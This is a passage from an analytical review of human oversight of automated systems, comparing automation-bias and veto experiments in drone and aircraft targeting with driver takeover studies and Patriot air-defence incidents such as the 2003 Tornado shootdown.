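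In 13 cases, operators at level 6 correctly called off an attack after the plan changed. They used the veto box in only five of these cases. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. An armed force that counted only vetoes would have missed those eight interventions.

Unexpectedly, the level 4 group did worst. The software gave advice on timing, and operators responded by trying to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once. They repeatedly asked for postponements and overlooked threats on the map. Some operators who relied on a timeline tried to fire when it showed an attack was due, but the drone was circling the wrong target. Considering the advice took time and drew operators' attention away from where the weapons would land.

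Across all levels, most of the drones' waiting time (63 percent in the quiet session and 72 percent in the busy one) built up because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Mitchell and colleagues inferred that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however capable the vehicles become.

### Pilots who only release the weapon

A common proposal is to let software find and identify the target but leave the firing to a person. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tried this division with 12 experienced pilots from general and commercial aviation. They flew a simulator along a set path while watching a panel of lights and gauges. Targets shaped like cubes, spheres and pyramids appeared on the ground about once a minute, and each shape required a different weapon.

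The pilots did everything by hand in three of the five trials. In another, the computer found and identified the targets and selected the weapon, but the pilot had to check the choice and fire. In the fifth, the computer fired as well. The pilots flew most accurately in the fully automated trial and least accurately when they did everything by hand. They took 3.28 seconds on average to react to the lights and gauges when they kept control of the weapon, and 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. Hancock suggests that pilots felt free to look away from the targets if they knew nothing could be fired without their consent, but kept watching for a shot if they couldn't prevent it.

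Hancock takes the results as support for letting pilots decide when to release a weapon. The results support this as a way of organising a cockpit, since the pilots had attention left over for other instruments. They provide little evidence about whether the pilots would have stopped more wrong attacks. The computer chose the wrong weapon only once in each automated trial, for the last target, so the whole experiment contained 24 such failures. The pilots also performed almost perfectly at every setting, which makes the settings hard to compare.

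The failures were also easy to recognise. A pyramid is clearly not a cube, whereas a photograph of a roof and a lorry may not show whether a building is a bakery. The pilots had a reason to pay attention, because Hancock told them before the fully automated trial that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. They missed an error only once. But the computer had already fired by then and they had been unable to prevent the errors, so their accurate answers show that they knew what had gone wrong, not that they controlled the targeting.

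Software that recognises targets can also leave people with more attention for their surroundings. In the experiments in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), participants supervised a drone and a ground robot. They identified targets within six seconds of their appearance, answered radio messages and watched a map for units that moved. With automated target recognition, they noticed more of the movements, knew more about the situation and had a lower workload. They noticed still more movements, and their workload was lower still, when the help came only after a participant had started to miss movements.

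Parasuraman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants noticed 79 percent of the symbols that moved on a military map, but only 37 percent when something else on the screen distracted them at that moment. An approver with spare attention might notice that a convoy of civilians has entered the target area. That is useful, but noticing that the software has misidentified the target is a different skill.

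### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiments in this field, testing 9,000 adults in 2022 and publishing the results in 2024. The participants lived in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples covered only cities. Participants who knew least about AI tended slightly towards algorithm aversion. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more.

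In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They invited 529 and got complete answers from 236. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from what the screen described as either an AI system or a human analyst. They also read that the adviser either had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or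 change their first answer.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often people changed an answer to match wrong advice from the AI. They used only the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed their answers this way in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent.

The researchers think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. There is some reason to doubt that training with AI contributed, because the cadets knew much more about AI than the civilians, but a participant's AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the statistical model. The model also adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and accuracy in practice, but not for country, although all the cadets were at an American academy and the civilians came from nine countries.

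The three-year gap is another problem, because chatbots became widely popular between 2022 and 2025, and people's willingness to take advice from an AI may have risen or fallen. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft was the same task in both years. The task was the same, but only a new civilian sample could show whether that willingness changed.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The researchers see the cadets' response to the testing claim as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system deserves more trust. In this experiment, however, advice was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described as tested. The cadets were responding to a label, which is sensible only if labels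 are written carefully. An officer who hears that a targeting program is "extensively tested" is in the same position, and may not know whether the tests resembled the current war.

### What the percentages count

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. The 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds, for a total of 1,180. Four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds should have had it. The published percentages use a total of 516 rounds, so they seem to cover every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The civilian total fits the same pattern.

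| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changes of answer to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Published rate | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Approximate rate if half the advice was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Model's estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows come from different calculations but agree closely. About one cadet in 12 and more than one civilian in six changed an answer to match wrong advice. The cadets still did better by roughly the same ratio. The model's margins of error, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, don't overlap.

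The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If half the advice was right, the cadets' 229 rejections of correct advice would be about 89 percent of the rounds in which the advice was correct, and the civilian figure would be about 90 percent. Those rates are hard to believe, particularly for the cadets, who had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice and would often have reached the same answer before seeing the advice.

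This is probably because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Someone who had already answered correctly, received correct advice and changed nothing would count as averse to algorithms. The published figures don't separate these people from those who rejected correct advice and kept a wrong answer, so they don't show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that cadets and civilians were equally averse.

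An approver may also let a wrong recommendation through without changing their answer, because they had already made the same mistake as the software. Suppose 100 cadets each receive wrong advice, and 77 had first identified the aircraft correctly, the same rate as during practice. If eight of them then switch, 69 end up with the right answer and 31 with the wrong one. Automation bias accounts for eight of the 31 errors. The other 23 cadets were wrong before the advice confirmed their answer. Civilians got only 52 percent right during practice, barely better than chance. If 18 out of 100 switched from right to wrong, 34 would end up right and 66 wrong.

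These estimates are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and the real ones did. But they suggest that most of the difference between cadets and civilians in stopping wrong identifications came from how well they could recognise an aircraft. Training on automation bias would be of little help to approvers who can't recognise the targets they are shown.

Participants had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, which people who approve software nominations usually don't do. An officer who first sees a building with the label "weapons store" and a score of 92 may never form an independent opinion. People also tend to stand by an answer they have already given. Both points suggest that the experiment underestimates how often approvers accept wrong nominations, though it didn't test this.

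The experiment also did not test errors of omission, and someone who is good at rejecting wrong labels may still overlook what the software fails to mark. In the rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so they had no second chance to catch something they had missed. The participants were also answering a survey that took the cadets about 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit. They did not face the fatigue of a long shift or the pressure of a commander waiting for the next target.

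### Why more accurate software can be harder to correct

About half the AI's advice in the aircraft test was wrong. Software with that error rate would be useless to an army, so people who approve real targets probably encounter errors much less often. Rarer errors mean fewer bad nominations, but they can also make a person less likely to catch any particular one.

Kahn and colleagues take the review by Lyell and Coiera to show that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but the consistently accurate aids in that review differed from the others in both accuracy and consistency. Users of an aid that is good on some days and poor on others get regular reminders to check it, which users of a consistently good aid do not. The finding therefore doesn't establish that people would check software that is right 99 percent of the time less carefully than software that is right 95 percent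 of the time, though that seems likely.

Even an unbiased person would often be right to defer to accurate software. Suppose an officer working alone can correctly tell whether an object is a rocket launcher 90 percent of the time, and the software is right 99 percent of the time. They judge the same 1,000 objects, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 108 objects, and the software will be right about 99 of these and the officer about nine. The officer will make 100 errors by always relying on their own judgement, compared with ten by always deferring to the software.

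Deferring is clearly the better of these two policies, but it lets through all of the software's errors. The officer has the formal power to refuse any target but good reason never to do so, and the officer's judgement therefore changes nothing. The officer relies on the software no more than its accuracy warrants, so this is not automation bias.

The officer's judgement would matter more if the software were less accurate. If the software were right only 80 percent of the time, their answers would differ on 260 objects, and the officer would be right about 180 of them. The officer should then overrule the software every time they differ. That would still leave 100 errors, ten times as many as when an officer defers to the accurate software, so targeting software should not be made less accurate to give its users more to do.

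To do better than always deferring, the officer needs some way to tell the nine cases from the 99. Overall accuracy doesn't provide one, but knowledge that the software lacks could help. An officer who sees only the software's picture and score has no such knowledge, so each disagreement looks like another case in which the officer is probably mistaken.

In practice, the errors of people and software are probably related. Engineers tend to find and fix the obvious failures first, so the errors that remain may involve objects that would fool anyone, such as a long lorry with pipes under a tarpaulin. If the officer also misjudged five of the ten objects that the software got wrong, the two would agree on those five, and nothing would prompt a second look.

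Rare errors are also difficult to study. If 12 people each see one wrong recommendation, a group that misses one error in five would still catch all 12 about 7 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that people miss fewer than one error in 20, researchers would need to see them catch 59 errors in a row. If the software is wrong once in 100 recommendations, that would take about 5,900 recommendations. Most researchers instead make the software wrong far more often than an army would tolerate, so they learn little about how people respond to a wrong recommendation after approving several hundred correct ones.

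## What driver takeover studies show, and how far they apply

Researchers who study automated cars have a practical way to observe rare errors: they let people ride for 15 or 30 minutes in a car that drives itself faultlessly, then stage one event that only the driver can deal with. Each driver provides only one observation, so these studies need many drivers. But each observation comes from someone who has just got used to a machine that works, a condition that few targeting experiments come close to reproducing.

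Only some of the findings on drivers apply to people who approve targets. Both have to step in when a machine goes wrong, but a driver can see the road and has a few seconds to brake, while an approver works from a screen and often has much longer.

### Who watches and who responds

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. This scale is separate from the ten levels of 1978, and only Levels 2 and 3 matter here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and notice without help when the car is about to make a mistake. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching while the car stays within set conditions, such as a motorway in dry daylight. When the car reaches the limits of those conditions, it issues a takeover request, and the driver must respond.

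Mütze (2024) points out in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council, that the two kinds of car behave almost alike on a motorway. They differ mainly in the role that the rules give the driver. Mütze thinks it is unfair to drivers to argue, as some people do, that a Level 2 system can be less capable because a person will cover its gaps, since drivers answer for a machine that does nearly all the work. Armed forces that call targeting software "decision support" put the approver in a similar position.

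An automation level describes what the driver should be doing, but *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) proposes describing what drivers actually do. By its account, two people in identical cars are in different states if one watches the road constantly and the other only glances up now and then. This is close to the distinction between formal role and actual control. The paper also sorts takeovers by whether the car or the driver starts them. Without a request from the car, the driver has to recognise the need to take over and act unprompted. An approver usually has to reject a wrong nomination unprompted too, but most of the driving research is about takeover requests.

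### A takeover in the simulator

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical experiment. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in the company's simulator, which had a complete car body on a moving platform, while the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told the participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it signalled them to take over. The participants were also given a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console.

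After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved and revealed an accident in their lane. A tone and an icon signalled them to take over. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had seven, which at that speed is about 167 and 233 metres. A second group of 17 people drove the same road by hand and received no warning. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 drivers from the automated group and 13 from the manual one.

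Driver takeover studies measure takeover time and the quality of the driving that follows. Gold and colleagues counted a takeover from when the driver first turned the wheel at least two degrees or pressed the brake at least ten percent, since smaller movements may be unintentional. To assess quality, they recorded how hard the car braked or swerved, because a car becomes unstable near the limit of its tyres' grip. They also recorded whether drivers checked for other traffic.

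| Average | Five-second warning | Seven-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with more time used part of it to decide. Those who braked started about one second later after the longer warning, which left roughly one of the two extra seconds for the manoeuvre. With the shorter warning, three drivers were overwhelmed and stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The simulated lane was always empty, but on a real road some of those who did not look might have hit another car.

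Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers given a shorter warning react faster but generally perform worse. Their evidence for worse performance is mixed, because the difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.419). The difference between automated and manual driving has stronger statistical support, though the manual groups had only five and eight people. Drivers taking over from automation with seven seconds' warning still manoeuvred about twice as hard as manual drivers with five seconds. The two extra seconds did not make up for the manual drivers' existing knowledge of what was around them.

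### Unhurried takeovers and slow drivers

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, an article in the engineering magazine Eureka. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

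A driver who takes 25 seconds to take over may not have needed that long, since someone who knows that nothing is urgent may finish reading a paragraph first. People are usually much quicker in emergencies. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found that takeover times in urgent situations had a median of 2.5 seconds but were sometimes as long as 15 seconds.

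Stanton, quoted in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, advises designers to plan for the full range of takeover times instead of the average. For example, if 90 of 100 drivers took over in three seconds and the other ten needed 20, the average would be 4.7 seconds. A ten-second warning would be more than twice the average but still too short for ten of the drivers.

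*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies to find out what affects how quickly drivers take over. On average, people took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. The average and the spread of takeover times rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to produce more very slow takeovers.

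Two members of the meta-analysis team identified two relevant limits of it in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020). The meta-analysis used the average from each study, so individual drivers may have taken far longer, and these outliers are the people who crash. It also examined takeover time but not takeover quality. Liang (2025), reviewing research on how much time drivers need, nevertheless credits the meta-analysis with observing that longer time budgets generally lead to slower but better takeovers. That may well be true, but it needs support from experiments that measured quality, such as Gold's, where the evidence was mixed.

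Drivers need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving. They also cite evidence that people respond faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. Simulator studies may therefore overstate how long experienced users need.

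### Rules on warning time

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since an amendment in 2022 some may drive at up to 130 km/h. If a driver ignores a takeover request, the car must stop itself. The original version let the car begin stopping no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless something had seriously failed.

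Ten seconds is longer than either warning in Gold's experiment but much shorter than the slowest unhurried takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's. The second requirement, that the car must have a safe way to continue if nobody responds, probably protects people more than the ten-second figure does.

At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching the road, so the rules are mainly about attention. The 2024 UN rules for these systems require the car to warn drivers who look away. Mütze objects that the rules tolerate up to five seconds of distraction, 2.5 times what is considered safe. A car at 130 km/h covers 180 metres in five seconds. He also doubts that cameras can solve the problem, since a driver may look at the road without paying attention to it.

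### Eyes on the hazard and hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for that doubt, from three experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each person sat at the wheel of an automated Volvo as it followed another car around a Swedish test track at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead, and no takeover request sounded. Drivers could have seen the object earlier, on a bend 14 seconds before they reached it, but the car in front then hid it.

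| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief instruction to supervise a car able to drive the whole route | None | The car braked by itself; six drivers steered away, only one of them before it braked |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | To watch the road | Five hit the bag |
| 30 | Half-hour class with videos of obstacles the car would not detect | To watch the road | Seven hit the bag or balloon car |
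| 30 | The same class | To watch the road and hold the wheel | Nine hit the bag or balloon car |

The first group shows how quickly drivers' supervision can deteriorate. Eleven of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one looked at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the balloon car appeared.

Reminders largely kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The drift should have taught the drivers that the car made mistakes. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag, and all five had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

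In the third experiment, drivers were explicitly told in the class that the car would not detect objects on the road, but 16 of the 60 still crashed. Requiring hands on the wheel made no detectable difference, and seven of the nine people who crashed under that requirement were holding the wheel at the time. Across the groups in which the car did not brake, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed.

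Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what drivers expected. One driver had been about to steer but thought the car would avoid the bag. Others were sure the car would brake for an obstacle because it had braked properly for the vehicle in front throughout the drive. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others.

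Trust is a plausible cause, but the researchers asked about it after the event, when drivers who had just hit a balloon may have been looking for an explanation. Attention also mattered more than the study's conclusion suggests. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash. The setting may also have inflated the numbers, because there was no other traffic, test leaders were in the car, and some drivers assumed that a staged collision would be harmless. No one drove the route manually for comparison.

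So the 28 percent figure applies only to that track, not to real roads or other settings. But the study does show that a person who is looking, holding the controls and aware of the machine's limits can still fail to step in when necessary. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the responses of 76 drivers in the same kind of test and found that those who crashed were later at every step of responding. These were apparently the same drivers, so the paper adds detail but is probably not independent confirmation.

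### A crash in California

Official investigators have documented overreliance on driving automation on public roads. In 2018, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, crashed in Mountain View, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose findings Mütze quotes, found that the system's limitations led it to steer the car into the area that divides a motorway from an exit. It also found that the driver did not respond because of overreliance on the automation and distraction, probably by a mobile phone game.

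The driver in the California crash seems not to have been watching at all, unlike most of those who failed on the Swedish track. An attention reminder might have helped that driver, but not the five people who looked straight at the bag. A single investigation can't show how often such crashes happen or whether drivers without the system would have had fewer. It does show that overreliance can occur even when the driver's own life is in real danger.

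Mütze also describes a study that argued Autopilot users stayed attentive because the system regularly made mistakes. He rightly calls it unacceptable to make cars fail on purpose to keep drivers alert.

### Recent evidence on noticing and acting

Newer research separates noticing a hazard from responding to it. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had 48 people drive through a simulated town, partly by hand and partly with a Level 2 system that let them take their hands off the wheel. The researchers told participants that the system couldn't detect hazards and that they would have to intervene. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it. Only some of these events became dangerous.

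Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers generally saw the hazards equally early with and without automation. They looked sooner with automation at one hazard, a pedestrian on the left who stopped at the kerb (after 1.58 seconds instead of 2.07). But drivers using automation responded later to danger. When a pedestrian stepped out from the left, manual drivers responded on average 0.58 seconds before the danger materialised, whereas drivers using automation responded 0.39 seconds after it. In the other two dangerous events, automation delayed the response by roughly 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. Drivers using automation were also less likely to slow down or steer as a precaution for pedestrians who did not cross.

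The instructions may account for part of the delay. Lee and colleagues asked participants to keep the automation switched on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait. An approver under orders to keep strikes moving has a similar reason. Surprise and misplaced trust don't explain the delay very well, because the hazards were frequent and participants knew the car would miss them. Perhaps people act later because they have to interrupt something already running.

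Expert drivers can do better. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional Dutch driving assessors, who train experienced drivers to become examiners, into real traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back at a dummy set of controls while a hidden human driver imitated a Level 3 system, which doesn't require its user to keep watching the road. The assessors kept checking their surroundings anyway, and they took over on 43 occasions without being asked, for example to prepare for merging traffic. The researchers infer that safe use of such a system requires active monitoring and anticipation. However, they had told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system, and had asked them to think aloud. The experiment shows that a few skilled people can stay alert for about an hour under those conditions, but not that they would do so unobserved after months of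 routine.

### When the car recommends an action

One driving experiment comes closer to targeting software because the car advised its driver on what to do. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, 25 people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h towards a much slower vehicle. Twelve seconds before the car would reach that vehicle, the seat vibrated as a signal to take over. They then had to decide whether to brake or change lanes, based on how close a group of fast cars was behind them.

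Each person tried four versions. One gave only the vibration, and another also highlighted the slow vehicle. The third coloured the road to show whether the next lane was free, and the fourth showed the recommended manoeuvre with an arrow. None of the displays made people's first reaction faster, but the coloured road and the arrow both led to more correct decisions.

Correct advice therefore helps a person who has just stopped playing a game, and information about the free lane helped without making the choice for them. Eriksson and colleagues warn that a wrong arrow could send a driver into an occupied lane, but they did not test such errors and left them to future research. Their result supports giving approvers relevant evidence in a usable form, but it gives no reason to think approvers would reject a bad recommendation.

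### Meaningful control applied to cars

Philosophers and engineers have also used cars to study how to measure meaningful human control. Suryana's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), examines the conditions of tracking and tracing. To help cars respond to human reasons, Suryana interviewed experts about everyday dilemmas and built software that scores possible paths by how well they serve the people involved. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, its passengers may want to pass, while the cyclist wants enough room. The software has to express these reasons as numbers and balance them. Kozlovski doubted that this remedy would work for choices without a common unit of value. People can also tolerate disagreement about how long to wait behind a cyclist more easily than disagreement about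 how many civilians to endanger.

Suryana then studied whether control can be observed in practice, using simulator experiments and the experiences of people who use Tesla's partially automated systems. Records of driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking. For example, if a driver keeps braking where the car would have carried on, the car is evidently missing something that matters to the driver. But Suryana found that behaviour alone cannot establish tracing, which depends on what people understand about the system and their own responsibility. Two drivers may behave the same way even though only one knows that the car can miss a stationary lorry.

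The same limit should apply to an approver's records. They might show that an officer opened the evidence, spent 40 seconds on it and clicked "approve", but not whether the officer understood the score or expected to answer for the strike. Someone would have to ask the officer to find that out. Suryana also defends the proposition that operators feel responsible only while they perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, approvers may not feel responsible, since they are often far from the danger and their software may make a target look like any other item on a list.

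### How approvers resemble drivers

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) compare American policy on weapons and cars. They observe that people fear autonomy in weapons because humans might lose control over life and death, whereas many in transport welcome it because it removes the need for a driver. They sort human control in both fields into direct and indirect forms, and argue that detailed rules should differ between applications. An officer who refuses a target exercises direct control, at least in the usual sense of the word, while the people who decide where the software may operate influence the outcome indirectly. Takeover studies apply almost entirely to direct control.

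An approver's work resembles a Level 2 driver's in that both mostly watch the output of a machine that is usually right. Lu and colleagues mention that some researchers think this arrangement may be more hazardous than either less or more automation, because people cannot stay vigilant for long. Unlike drivers, approvers have to press a button for every target, which could keep them more involved or could become a habit.

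Failures are also rare in both jobs, and after a long run of successes people come to expect another. For some of the drivers in Sweden, thirty minutes without a fault outweighed a class on the car's limits. An officer who has approved 300 sound nominations has had more practice accepting the software's output than those drivers had relying on the car, and may likewise remember the training but not apply it to the target on the screen.

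The most useful parallel is that supervisors in both fields can mistake readiness for understanding. They can easily check whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, or whether an officer is at the terminal, how long the officer spends on each target and whether each approval is signed. These checks don't show whether the person has recognised a mistake. The drivers who held the wheel and hit the bag would have passed any such check until the moment of impact.

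### How approvers differ from drivers

A takeover request warns the driver that the machine has reached its limit. A wrong nomination comes with no such warning, so the approver must notice the error before responding to it. Studies that measure response time from the moment an alarm sounds do not include the time this takes. Software could mark the nominations it rates as uncertain, which would make research on alerts relevant to those nominations, but errors it rates with high confidence would remain unmarked.

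A driver can also look through the windscreen and see a bag that the car's sensors have missed, while an approver mostly sees what the software has selected. The drivers on the Swedish track therefore had better independent evidence than many approvers do. Their crashes are a reason to doubt that giving approvers a live video feed would be enough by itself, although an approver without one may have no chance of noticing the mistake.

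Drivers also find out quickly when they were wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, people who had already experienced a takeover were faster the next time, and a driver who hits a bag in the road would probably learn from it too. After a strike, the damage assessment may confirm that the intended building collapsed without revealing that it was a bakery, so an officer could approve wrong targets for months and become more confident in the software.

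An officer approving a strike usually has more time than a driver taking over a car. A driver at motorway speed can't hesitate for long, and braking sharply may cause another accident. An officer considering a strike on a fuel depot planned for next week can usually request another image, ask a colleague or refuse. Refusing can endanger friendly troops if the depot supplies an attack on them, but the officer's time budget depends largely on policy, while the driver's depends on speed and distance.

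Doing nothing also had a different effect on the test track, where the car kept going unless the driver stopped it, whereas forces that need approval may not attack until somebody gives it. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 realised too late that they had to intervene. If the car had needed their consent to drive on, many of those 11 might have avoided crashing because they hesitated. Drivers who fully trusted the car would presumably have consented and crashed anyway.

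### What carries over to approvals and vetoes

These differences make a timed veto much closer to driving than an approval is. The table applies the main findings to both.

| Finding from driving | Approving targets on a list | Timed veto |
|---|---|---|
| Some people see a hazard but expect the machine to deal with it | Applies, though hesitation delays the attack | Applies closely, because hesitation lets the attack proceed |
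| Training and attention checks do not prevent every failure | Applies | Applies |
| Response times vary widely, and other tasks lengthen them | Matters if commanders set a pace or deadline | Applies, and the slowest responses matter most |
| Sounds and vibrations get a faster response than visual alerts | Applies only to nominations that the software marks as doubtful | An alert can announce the attack but doesn't reveal an error |
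| Crash rates, braking forces and time to stabilise steering | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The finding on response times matters most in practice for a veto. Mitchell and colleagues' operators had up to 30 seconds to stop their drones from firing. In Eriksson and Stanton's study, one driver who was not under time pressure needed almost 26 seconds just to take the wheel. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because clicking on a box requires less skill than driving and an officer who knows that a missile is about to launch will hurry. But the officer must also decide whether to stop the launch. If it takes eight seconds to turn from another task, 15 to examine the picture and ten to check whether an ambulance seen nearby has left, the officer needs 33 seconds, and a weapon with a 30-second limit will fire before the last check is finished.

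Basing the limit on the average would make this worse. If 90 officers in 100 took 20 seconds to assess a target and the other ten took 60, the average would be 24 seconds, below a limit of 30. The ten slow assessments would come too late, and they are likely to include the most difficult cases, where a careful officer has noticed something odd and wants to look again. Under an approval rule, the same ten officers would only delay the attack, provided that nobody treats their silence as consent or pushes them to keep up with the software.

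Drivers respond sooner in emergencies, but that doesn't justify a tighter limit. Urgency speeds people up without giving them knowledge they lack, as the needless stops and swerves in Gold's experiment showed.

An armed force cannot use any of the driving figures to determine how many seconds an approver needs. Regulation 157 gives ten seconds to a driver who has heard an alarm, can see the road and knows how to drive. That would be a poor guide for an officer who gets no alarm and must work out from a photograph of a roof what the people under it are doing.

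## Air defence crews and the power to veto

The longest record of people supervising machines that identify targets comes from air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces modern close-range systems to the late 1970s, when navies wanted guns and missiles that could find, track and fire at low-flying missiles faster than a crew could. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so the software identifies the threat and the crew has the formal power to approve or veto the shot. Air defence crews have made these decisions in war, whereas laboratory studies of timed vetoes and driver takeovers rely on staged failures. Official investigators have reconstructed several wartime decisions that killed friendly aircrew or civilians.

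### Patriot's automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how Patriot's automatic mode came into general use. In this mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote the paper.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for crews to approve each shot, so the crews switched to automatic, and the Army was very pleased with the result. Hawley cites anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly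 aircraft, but the Army went on to reduce both the experience and the training of its crews.

Hawley had warned against this in 1992, in the first version of the automation guide that the Army laboratory published in 2005. British and American inquiries also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system, which supports his account, although he may have been inclined to see his prediction of an accident confirmed.

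### A Tornado on the way home

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Nearby, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

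Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The missing reply must have looked to the crew like confirmation, but the classification already depended on it. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the airmen no warning of it.

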